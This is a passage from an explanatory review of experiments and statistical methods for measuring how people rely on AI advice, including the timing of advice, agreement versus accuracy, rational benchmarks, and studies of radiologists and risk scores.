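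The concurrent experiment used 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each classifier. Each person labelled all 256 images in four rounds, with the AI's shading shown on 48 images per round and not on the other 16. Because the images came in random order, a median of 15 people saw each image unaided and 45 saw it with advice, as the item-response model requires.

Another 75 people took part in the sequential experiment, 25 for each classifier. They labelled 192 images, giving an answer and a confidence level before the shading appeared and again afterwards. In both experiments, participants learned the right answer after every image.

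Average accuracy with the AI's help was nearly the same in both orders:

| | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 57% | 56% |
| Classifier B | 62% | 61% |
| Classifier C | 68% | 65% |

All three classifiers improved people's accuracy. Classifier A was less accurate than people on average, but it still helped because they could take its advice when they were unsure and its confidence was high. With classifiers B and C, people were about as accurate as the classifier alone.

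Tejeda and colleagues then used their model to infer switching from the concurrent data and compared it with the switching they could observe in the sequential data. In both datasets, people switched more when they were less confident, when the AI was more confident and when the classifier was more accurate overall. The amount of switching differed somewhat between the two, and the paper claims only a qualitative match.

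Finally, they tested how well people had used the advice. They kept each participant's estimated skill and confidence fixed, generated random policies (sets of switching probabilities), and calculated how accurate the participant would have been under each one. Compared with these random policies, the average participant's policy ranked at the 97th percentile for classifier A, the 87th for B and the 92nd for C, though a few individuals ranked much lower.

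These high ranks are only weak evidence that people used the advice well, because any sensible habit will beat most random policies. A random policy might, for example, have someone take advice more often when they are sure of their own answer than when they are guessing. The ranks also don't show how many more images people could have labelled correctly with the best policy.

### How far the experiment supports the method

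The match between the orders is encouraging and is the main evidence that the method works. The model did not use the sequential data, so it could have produced a quite different pattern. But the comparison tests both whether the model recovers switching correctly and whether people switch in the same way in both orders. If the patterns had differed, we could not have told which assumption was wrong, and a match might in principle come from two errors that cancel out. A more direct test, which Tejeda and colleagues don't report, would be to hide most of the first answers in the sequential data, estimate the switching from the rest, and compare the estimate with what the hidden answers show.

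They did test the model's predictions on concurrent decisions it had not been fitted to. The model reproduced the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. The display may partly explain this, because a participant who rejected the AI's top category could still pick the one with the second-darkest shading, and the model does not count that as the AI's influence.

The evidence that the two orders lead to equal accuracy is weaker than the table suggests. Tejeda and colleagues base the claim on Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the orders differ in accuracy and that they don't. The paper reports only that all the values were below 1, which favours no difference. But a value of 0.1 would be fairly strong evidence of no difference, while 0.9 would be hardly any. With 20 people in one group and 25 in the other, the study could also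 easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

The conditions also helped people to use the advice well. Tejeda and colleagues point out that most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are unsure, and that participants learned from feedback when to believe the classifier. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers ran an earlier version of the experiment with 132 people and only the concurrent order, and reached similarly favourable conclusions. They suggest that the results were also favourable because having to rate one's confidence makes a person stop and think about the evidence. Few workplaces ask for such a rating, so staff may think less before accepting advice than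 these participants did.

An assessor who copies the method must also collect enough unaided answers. Suppose a person gives 64 of them, as each participant did in the concurrent experiment, and gets half right. The 95% confidence interval for θ is then about 0.38 to 0.62. If the person agrees with right advice 80% of the time, α could be between 0.47 and 0.68, even if the 80% is exact. For someone who agrees equally often but gets 70% of the unaided cases right, the interval for α runs from 0 to about 0.5. Reliance is hardest to estimate for the most skilled people, because they would usually have given the right answer without advice. Pooling data across people and cases narrows these intervals.

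Assuming that people choose every wrong label equally often can make them seem to rely on the AI when they don't. People who can't make out a blurred cat are more likely to call it a dog than an oven, and the AI may make the same mistake. Suppose a person would call 30% of such cats dogs without help, has a θ of 0.6 and never switches. When the AI calls one of these cats a dog, the model predicts that the person will agree by coincidence less than 3% of the time. The person actually agrees 30% of the time, and the fitted model counts the excess as switching, with α = 0.28. An assessor can avoid this error by using the unaided answers to estimate how often people make each mistake.

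### When there is no private judgement

A more serious objection is that people may never form the independent judgement this inference assumes, because in the concurrent order the recommendation is on the screen when they first look at the case. Their final decisions may not show whether they formed one.

Compare two doctors who each read 100 scans with the AI's answer beside them. Both would be right half the time alone. The first studies every scan, forms a view, and switches in 60% of the cases where the AI disagrees. The second copies the AI's answer on 60 scans chosen at random without looking at them, and judges the other 40 alone. When the AI is right, the first doctor agrees with it in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of cases. The second agrees in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. The formulas are the same for any values:

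θ + (1 − θ)α = α + (1 − α)θ

They are also the same when the advice is wrong. Fitting the model would give α = 0.6 for both doctors, even though the first examined all 100 scans and the second examined only 40. A hospital that employs a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know which kind of doctor it has.

The way α varies gives some indication of whether people look at the case, because a person who copies without looking cannot copy more often on the cases they personally would find hard. Tejeda and colleagues' participants seemed to switch more when their own confidence was low, even at the same level of AI confidence, which suggests that most of them had at least glanced at the image. The order constraint weakens this evidence. In a workplace, records of how long people spent on a case and which parts of the file they opened would be more useful.

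A person's private judgement may also be "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice were less willing to give that answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. It suggests that the stakes affect whether advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. The study used questions designed to make the AI almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable AI. Still, a person who would have said "I don't know" without advice has no differing answer to give up, so it would be misleading to describe their acceptance of the advice as a switch.

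People can also respond to advice in ways the switching rule excludes. They may react against it, as some of Rader, Soll and Larrick's participants did with human advice. If someone would be right in 90% of cases alone but agrees with correct advice only 80% of the time, the rule gives α = −1, which is impossible for a probability.

People may also choose something near the recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a combination of fluids and drugs from a grid, with and without AI advice. The analysis counted how often they picked a plan that the AI had mentioned, a plan next to one on the grid, or something else. Whether participants moved to neighbouring plans depended on whether the advice was good or poor, and moving to them under poor advice helped preserve the quality of their decisions.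 The AI clearly influenced these choices, but a model that allows only keeping or switching would classify the neighbouring plan as the participant's own.

### Other models of the same behaviour

Li, Lu and Yin have developed several other models of advice-taking, some with further co-authors. *Decoding AI's Nudge* replaces the idea of a switch with the assumption that a person predicting diabetes from six facts about a patient gives each fact a weight. When the AI's answer comes with the case, it shifts those weights, by an amount that grows with the AI's stated confidence, and the person decides with the new weights. The shift is towards the AI's answer if the person trusts the AI and away from it if they distrust it, so the model can represent a reaction against advice.

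The researchers estimated the weights that people use without advice from a separate group of 53 participants who worked unaided. They then fitted the shift in those weights for each of 50 people who saw the advice with the case. The model predicted 80.0% of their remaining decisions, against 76.8% for the best of the standard machine-learning methods. It predicted only 67.3% of decisions in the unaided group, so it gives only a rough estimate of what people would have done alone. The researchers did not compare it with Tejeda and colleagues' model, and the two may be hard to tell apart. Shifting the weights changes the answer mainly in borderline cases, and a switching probability that rises when people are unsure has much the same effect.

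Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study how reliance changes with experience, a problem that Tejeda and colleagues leave for later. Their 245 participants predicted whether each of 20 people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and learned after each prediction whether it was right. The model gives each participant a hidden level of trust, low, medium or high, that can change after every case. It predicted acceptance of the AI's advice better than the alternative models did, and it suggests that trust is more stable when mistakes have worse consequences.

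Li and colleagues count any decision that matches the recommendation as acceptance, and their model doesn't include the judgement a person would have made without the advice. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases, so an expert who ignored it and got every case right would appear to have accepted its advice 15 times. The model may be useful for predicting what people will do next, but it can't show how much of their agreement with the AI is due to its advice.

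Collecting unaided answers takes time, and Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, try to do without them. They assume that a person's unaided judgement follows a standard statistical formula based on the facts of the case, and that the person then weighs the expected benefit of accepting the advice against that of rejecting it. They also divide people into types that differ in how much they fear mistakes. They then search for the combination of unaided judgements and responses to advice that best fits the assisted decisions. Cases in which the facts suggest one answer and the AI recommends another are especially informative.

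Lu and colleagues checked their inferred judgements against the answers of people who had judged loans or diabetes cases without AI. The inferred judgements predicted these answers nearly as well as a model trained on unaided answers did, and better when there were few unaided answers to train on. This makes the method useful to an assessor who has only old concurrent records. But the comparison for diabetes was probably with a weak model, since the data came from *Decoding AI's Nudge*, where the model of unaided decisions predicted them correctly only about two-thirds of the time. The method also depends entirely on its formulas for how people combine the facts of a case. If people combine them in some other way, the results may count part of their own judgement as the AI's influence, or the reverse, and an assessor could not detect the error from the assisted decisions alone.

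### Which order to study

Tejeda and colleagues argue that researchers should study reliance in the concurrent order because that is how many people use AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call asking for a first answer "somewhat artificial", since AI assistance is supposed to reduce people's workload. On this view, the sequential order gives cleaner measurements, but of a process that differs from how people use AI in practice.

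In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's level of reliance as, in effect, the switch fraction, which is undefined where the person and the AI agree. The definition makes sense only if the person has a prediction of their own and also consults the AI's. Guo and colleagues make both assumptions explicitly and write that it is "difficult to conceive of reliance" without them. They also assume that the analyst has access to the person's own prediction. In their worked example, 200 people judge 20 defendants alone and later judge the same 20 with the AI's advice. This keeps the advice and the case together in the second round, although people may remember their earlier answers.

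Like the opposing side, Tejeda and colleagues' model assumes a private judgement and requires some unaided answers. The two sides disagree about whether an analyst may estimate that judgement or must collect it.

Guo and colleagues are right about individual decisions. We can't say that a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis on a particular scan unless we know the doctor had made it, and no concurrent record can show that, however good the model. But their definition leaves out the doctor who copies the AI without looking at the scan, and most people would say that this doctor relies on the AI most.

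An assessor only needs to know how the decisions would have differed if the AI had been switched off. Randomly hiding the advice for some cases measures this directly, whether or not people form private judgements. The result applies to groups of cases, and it is a net figure, because people who react against the advice cancel out some of those who follow it. On this reading, α = 0.6 means that showing the advice removed 60% of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred.

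This reading supports studying the concurrent order where it is already in use, if the organisation can hide the advice for some cases. Where hiding it would be unsafe, as it might be in cancer screening, staff can judge past cases with known outcomes, some with the advice and some without. They may look harder at a case when they know no advice is coming, so the comparison measures the overall effect of having the AI, including any effort it saves them.

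## Judging whether the reliance was good

How much people rely on an AI does not show whether they should rely on it more or less, because accuracy also depends on which recommendations they follow. The loan officer in the 100-case example agreed with 86% of the AI's predictions and was right in 78% of cases. Agreeing with every prediction would have raised the officer's accuracy to 80%, the same as the AI's. Overriding only the 20 wrong predictions would have lowered agreement to 80% and raised accuracy to 100%.

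### Four outcomes

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how agreement and accuracy are related in the concurrent paradigm. They use "adherence" for agreement and sort final decisions into four outcomes, shown here with the loan officer's figures:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees | Correct adherence: 72 | Wrong adherence: 14 |
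| Officer overrides | Wrong overriding: 8 | Correct overriding: 6 |

The table needs only the recommendation, the final decision and the true answer, so an assessor can fill it in without first answers. In a yes/no task, correct adherence and correct overriding both produce right decisions, so the officer made 72 + 6 = 78 right decisions.

Compared with the AI working alone, each correct override adds one correct decision and each wrong override removes one. The officer made six correct overrides and eight wrong ones, so the final accuracy is two points below the AI's. To beat the AI with 14 overrides, the officer would need to get at least eight right.

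### How much accuracy a rate of agreement allows

Let A be the agreement rate, p the AI's accuracy and x the share of all cases that are correct adherence. The other three shares follow:

Wrong adherence = A − x

Wrong overriding = p − x

Correct overriding = 1 − A − p + x

Adding the two outcomes that produce right decisions gives:

Accuracy = 1 − A − p + 2x

For given values of A and p, accuracy depends only on x. A person can't correctly follow more recommendations than they follow in total, or more than the AI gets right, so x is at most the smaller of A and p. Putting that value into the formula gives:

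Highest possible accuracy = 1 − |A − p|

The lowest accuracy occurs when the person follows as many wrong recommendations as possible. If A is larger than 1 − p, there aren't enough wrong recommendations to account for all the agreement, so x must be at least A + p − 1. Otherwise x can be zero. Both cases give:

Lowest possible accuracy = |A − (1 − p)|

Finally, if agreement is unrelated to whether the AI is right, the person follows the same share of right and wrong recommendations. Then x = Ap, and on average:

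Accuracy without discernment = Ap + (1 − A)(1 − p)

With A = 0.86 and p = 0.80, the officer's accuracy could range from 66% to 94%, and overriding 14 predictions at random would give 71.6% on average. The officer's 78% is better than that, but far below the maximum.

Readers of a published experiment on a yes/no task can use the same formula to recover all four outcomes from the three totals. Solving it for x gives (accuracy + A + p − 1)/2. For the loan officer, x is (0.78 + 0.86 + 0.80 − 1)/2, or 0.72.

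Perfect accuracy is possible only when A, the rate of agreement with the AI, equals p, the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues call agreement above p over-reliance and agreement below it under-reliance. These labels describe a person's overall rate, whereas over-reliance in a single decision means following a wrong recommendation. Matching p is also a poor target, because it doesn't ensure that people override the right predictions. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, an officer who overrode 20 predictions at random would agree with it exactly 80% of the time but be right in only 68% of cases on average.

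Low agreement can make it impossible to beat the AI. The formula for the highest accuracy implies that A must exceed 2p − 1 for a person to be more accurate than the AI. That threshold is 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. A doctor who overrides a quarter of the recommendations of a 90% accurate AI will do worse than the AI, however well the doctor chooses which ones to override.

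People can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and who follows seven of ten recommendations from a 70% accurate AI, has an 18.3% chance of beating it. Even with 100 cases, the chance is about 31% if the AI is right 60% of the time and the person follows 95% of its advice. With the loan officer's figures, it would be only about one in a thousand.

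They also propose a score, Q, that runs from 0 at the lowest possible accuracy to 1 at the highest. The officer's Q is (78 − 66)/(94 − 66), or 0.43. The formula for Q includes the AI's accuracy, although they describe Q as independent of it and therefore suitable for comparing studies. A person with no discernment would score 0.20 at the officer's agreement rate, but 0.50 if they followed half the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI. Anyone who uses Q should report this chance level beside it.

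### What first answers add

The 94% ceiling assumes that the officer could override the AI in any case. First answers show that this is unrealistic. In ten cases, the officer and the AI gave the same wrong answer, and an officer who keeps every answer the AI shares will get all ten wrong. That lowers the ceiling to 90%. What happens in the 30 disagreements then determines the officer's accuracy:

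| What the officer does in the 30 disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 70% |
| Switches in 16, chosen at random | 75.3% on average |
| Switches in 16, as the officer actually did | 78% |
| Always switches | 80% |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 90% |

The officer's choice of when to switch was therefore worth 2.7 points. The comparison with 71.6%, which ignored first answers, suggested 6.4 points.

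That comparison is misleading because it mixes skill at judging loans with skill at judging advice. An officer who never saw the AI's prediction would agree with it 70% of the time and be right 70% of the time. The formula for accuracy without discernment gives 62% at that agreement rate, so this officer would seem to be discerning about advice they never saw. They know something about loans, so they disagree with the AI more often when it is wrong.

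An assessor of a concurrent process can make the better comparison by hiding the advice in some cases. Let u be people's accuracy when the advice is hidden and s the switch fraction estimated from the same cases. If people switched without regard to which answer was right, their accuracy would be:

Accuracy with blind switching = u + s(p − u)

With u = 0.70, s = 16/30 and p = 0.80, this is again 75.3%. Confirming an advantage of 2.7 points would probably take well over a thousand decisions, though. With 100 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 78% is about eight points either side.

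### A rational benchmark

To reach 90%, the officer would have to know which answer was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues propose a more realistic standard, the best that a rational decision-maker could do with the information available. This imaginary decision-maker sees the case, the human's own prediction and the AI's prediction, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff.

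Suppose that 20 of the officer's 30 disagreements with the AI concern salaried borrowers and ten concern self-employed ones. The AI is right in 17 of the first group and three of the second. A rational officer who knew this would take the AI's answer for salaried borrowers and their own for the self-employed, and would be right in 17 + 7 = 24 of the 30. If every right decision is worth the same, the framework compares four levels of performance:

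| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rational benchmark: the best use of both predictions | 84% |
| Best possible with the officer's actual 16 switches | 81.2% |
| Baseline: always follow the better of the two, here the AI | 80% |
| The officer's actual decisions | 78% |

The second row comes from making all 16 switches among the salaried borrowers, where the AI is usually right, and keeping the officer's own answer for the other four. Even this perfectly informed person loses 2.8 points by switching too rarely. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. The remaining 3.2 points, from 81.2% down to 78%, are the discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

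They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the two predictions could add. Here the gap is four points, so the reliance loss is 0.7 and the discrimination loss is 0.8. A total above 1 means the officer did worse than someone who always followed the AI.

The framework and the simple comparison of A with p lead to opposite conclusions about the officer. The officer agrees with 86% of the predictions of an 80% accurate AI, which is over-reliance by Schoeffer and colleagues' rule. But a rational officer would switch in 20 disagreements, and this one switched in 16, which is under-reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition. The second conclusion is more useful because the agreement rate includes ten mistakes that the officer and the AI share, and changing how often the officer switches can't correct them. The rational officer would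 agree with the AI in 90% of cases, which would also be over-reliance by Schoeffer and colleagues' rule.

Guo and colleagues also judge a decision by the information available when the person made it. If the officer follows the AI on a salaried borrower and the AI turns out to be wrong, the four-outcome table records wrong adherence. The decision was still sensible, because the AI is right in 85% of those disagreements. The framework measures losses in payoff, so a "wrong" rate of reliance adds almost no loss when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right. An organisation can also weight mistakes differently, as a bank might if it loses more money on a bad loan than on a lost customer.

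The distinction between the two losses changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this lowered their results very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so urging people to trust the AI less would have done little good.

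A second reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the rational benchmark barely exceeded the AI's own accuracy. People could hardly have achieved complementarity with any interface, so we can learn little about the explanations being tested from their failure to achieve it.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmark from the same cases they use to score it. When every case is different, as with written reviews, this comes close to assuming that the rational decision-maker already knows the answers, and makes real people look worse than they should. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method overfits, but report that their conclusions held when they grouped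 similar cases and calculated a more cautious benchmark.

To calculate either loss, an analyst needs the person's own prediction for each case, which a concurrent record lacks. The analyst can instead use unaided judgements of the same cases, preferably from the same people. If the judgements come from colleagues, the benchmark will miss anything that only the original person knew.

### Testing radiologists against the benchmark

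Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made such a comparison with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, gave its own probabilities based on the X-ray alone. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

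The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. Agarwal and colleagues used three designs:

| Radiologists | Patients each | How they saw them |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, 15 patients per condition |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
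| 35 | 50 | Each patient without the AI, then again with it |

The second design obtains a person's own judgement without asking for a first answer just before the advice. Each radiologist read a case with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start, as in any concurrent process, and read the same case unaided in another session. The radiologists moved towards a prediction they could see but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, which suggests that the two-week gap between sessions was long enough.

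Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the standard. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong. The main results held under several other definitions of the standard, including one that kept only the cases where the panel gave a clear answer.

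The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not make them more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their probabilities about 4% closer to the panel's verdict. Because the radiologists had this extra information, a good combination of their judgments and the AI's should have been more accurate than either alone.

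The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. It made readings worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent. A rational radiologist could ignore an unhelpful prediction, so seeing one should never make their decisions worse on average.

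To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the readings for which they had the same radiologist's judgement with and without the AI:

log odds of the aided judgement = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of the unaided judgement

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A rational reader would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI (b) and 0.88 for their own judgement (d).

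Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely, and the AI gives a prediction that is nine times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, a rational radiologist would move to 90%. A radiologist who gives that evidence a weight of 0.26 moves only to about 64%.

Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its information but doesn't explain why advice made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that a reader who makes only this mistake, and gives their own judgement its proper weight, will still benefit from the advice, because they adjust their assessment in the right direction, though not far enough. Some readings got worse because the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

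This can mislead. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow estimates a 40% probability. The AI gives 30% for the same image. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the finding because it is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as a separate opinion will raise their estimate, to about 50% with the weights above. But the radiologist has already raised their estimate because of the shadow, and an AI figure of only 30% for an image with such a shadow may be a reason to lower it.

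Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those, advice moved the radiologists' probabilities an average of 0.042 further from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the mistaken calculation pointed in the right direction and didn't overshoot, and advice moved the probabilities 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4%, the calculation pointed in the right direction but could overshoot, and advice moved the probabilities 0.032 further away.

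The evidence that radiologists underweighted the AI is fairly strong, since b was well below d in all three versions of the model. The evidence that they ignored the overlap is less direct. The version that treats the two judgements as independent fitted much better than the others and was the only one to reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. But the analysis assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything their reading shared with the AI's. If they noticed something in the image that didn't affect those probabilities, the estimate of what a rational reader would have done could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers.

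The radiologists also differed widely, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a hospital would usually do best to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Even where the AI's advice helped most, the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they learned to combine the two sources properly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with the AI's help.

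### Reading a claim that reliance improved

When a paper claims that an explanation or interface improved reliance, the reader needs to know whether people agreed with the AI more often or became better at telling good advice from bad. Either can raise accuracy. If an explanation persuaded the loan officer to copy every prediction, accuracy would rise from 78% to 80%, but the officer would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

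Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example. People who can't tell right advice from wrong follow half the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI, and half their decisions are right. One explanation of the AI's advice cuts agreement to 30%, and every recommendation they still follow is right. Another raises agreement to 90%, but every recommendation they still reject is right, so they are wrong to reject it. Decision accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, even though the first group now tells right advice from wrong as well as its agreement rate allows, and the second does so as badly as its rate allows.

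Their analysis of two real experiments shows what to look for. Liu and colleagues (2021) compared static with interactive explanations, while some of the Karlsruhe team (2024) tested explanations that highlighted either task-relevant or gendered features. The fourth column here applies the formula for accuracy without discernment to their figures:

| Condition | AI's accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy without discernment | Actual accuracy |
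|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanations | 67.4% | 85.9% | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Interactive explanations | 67.4% | 87.9% | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| No explanation | 57.1% | 59.6% | 51.4% | 59.5% |
| Task-relevant features | 57.1% | 61.0% | 51.6% | 56.9% |
| Gendered features | 57.1% | 56.5% | 50.9% | 58.0% |

In the first experiment, people did no better than if they had overridden the same number of recommendations at random, and making the explanations interactive did not help. In the second, people did better than random overriding, but neither type of explanation increased that advantage. Schoeffer and colleagues credit the gendered explanations with bringing people's rate of agreement with the AI closer to its accuracy of 57.1%. But decisions were slightly less accurate than with no explanation, so it is hard to see this as an improvement.

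The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates the two effects by design. An AI assessed each car's price from photographs and from technical specifications, then combined the two assessments into one recommendation. Some of the 240 participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the recommendation more likely to be right. Participants still followed the recommendation more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

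Written explanations in the same experiment made decisions more accurate, but they too increased agreement with the AI without making its errors easier to detect. Accuracy can rise this way even if people's judgement doesn't improve. If people's agreement is unrelated to whether the AI is right, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 2p − 1 points of accuracy, where p is the proportion of cases the AI gets right. With a 75% accurate AI, ten more points of agreement would add five points of accuracy.

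When a study records first answers, the sum of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should rise if reliance has improved. If the first rises and the second falls by the same amount, people are switching more often but are no better at choosing when to switch. With concurrent data, the reader can compare actual accuracy in each condition with the accuracy predicted by the blind-switching formula, if the researchers hid the advice in some cases. Without such cases, a paper should at least report agreement with right and wrong advice separately. If both rose, the claim of better discrimination needs further evidence.

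Changing how often people agree with the AI can still help. The loan officer switches to the AI's answer too rarely, so a nudge towards the AI would make the decisions more accurate even if the officer learned nothing about when the AI is wrong. But that benefit lasts only while the AI is more accurate than the officer. If the economy changed and the AI's accuracy fell to 65%, an officer who had learned to copy it would also be right 65% of the time, five points below the officer's earlier accuracy alone.

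## What experiments with lay participants show about when to give advice

The order of advice may affect people's decisions for three main reasons. People who see the recommendation with the case may anchor on it, or they may accept it without analysing the case themselves. People who answer first may stick to their answer whatever the AI recommends. These mechanisms wouldn't all produce the same results for right and wrong advice, so experiments that report the two separately can help show which mechanisms matter.

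### What each mechanism predicts

If people anchor on the advice, concurrent advice pulls their decisions towards the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Asking them to answer before they see the advice would weaken this pull, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. Experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick give one reason to doubt this account, because participants who saw human advice first adjusted away from it.

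Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each AI recommendation and its explanation because it takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. Someone who has to answer before seeing the advice must look at the case, and so has some grounds for judging the advice. This should help people reject wrong advice without making them reject much right advice.

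A drawback of the sequential order is that people tend to stick to an answer they have already stated. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milan-Bicocca, Introzzi suggests that whichever answer comes first, the person's or the AI's, may have too much influence. If so, people who have committed to an answer would switch less often, whether the advice is right or wrong.

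| If this mechanism is at work | Effect of a first answer when the AI is right | Effect of a first answer when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the advice | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Skipping one's own analysis | Little change | More accurate |
| Sticking to a stated answer | Less accurate | More accurate |

Anchoring on the advice and sticking to an answer predict the same pattern, so accuracy can't tell them apart. In both cases, whether a first answer helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy:

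Change in accuracy = (1 − p) × gain when the AI is wrong − p × loss when the AI is right

When an AI is right 75% of the time, people must gain three points of accuracy on its wrong recommendations to offset each point they lose on its right ones, and more than 12 when it is right 92.5% of the time.

### A first answer before a risk score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reported early evidence in favour of having people give their own answer before they see advice. Green and Chen recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks. In one, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant judged 40 past cases and answered in steps of 10%. Some saw no algorithmic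 estimate, some saw the estimate with the case, and some gave a first answer, saw the estimate and answered again.

Green and Chen scored each answer with this formula, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

Someone who answered 50% every time would score exactly 0.75, which is how well participants without the algorithm did on the defendants.

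| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Sequential order, first answers | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Sequential order, final decisions | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The sequential order produced the best final decisions in both tasks, but its lead over the concurrent order was only 0.008 and 0.011, or 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.041 and 0.019). These are about the p-values one would get by treating every estimate as independent, although each participant made 40. If Green and Chen calculated them that way, the evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks.

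The table also suggests that most of the improvement came from learning. Participants in the sequential order gave much better first answers than people who never saw the algorithm, and these first answers scored almost as well as the decisions of people who could see the estimate as they decided. They had apparently learned what a sensible estimate looks like from the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. The advice on the case itself added another 0.010 and 0.014.

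None of the three mechanisms predicts this kind of learning. People who answered first also didn't become better at telling when to believe the algorithm, since they relied on its good estimates no more than on its bad ones. Across all conditions, scores were higher where participants matched the algorithm more often. The advantage of the sequential order may therefore have come from more agreement with the algorithm, although people usually ask for a first answer in the hope of reducing that agreement.

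Another condition tested a stronger anchor by filling in the algorithm's estimate as each participant's answer. Participants had to change it if they disagreed. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who only saw the estimate.

Green and Chen also found that the sequential order reduced racial disparities in how people used the algorithm. When its estimate was higher than people's unaided estimates, it influenced judgements of black defendants more than white defendants. The gap in influence was 0.38 in the concurrent order and 0.07 in the sequential one, on a scale where 1 means adopting the algorithm's estimate completely. However, the two figures use different baselines. Influence in the sequential order is measured from the participant's own first answer, while influence in the concurrent order is measured from the average estimate of people who worked without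 the algorithm.

Comparing how far final decisions departed from the algorithm's estimates is better, because it needs no unaided baseline. In the concurrent order, participants' departures were 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. In the sequential order, the gap was 0.6 points.

### Making people think before they accept advice

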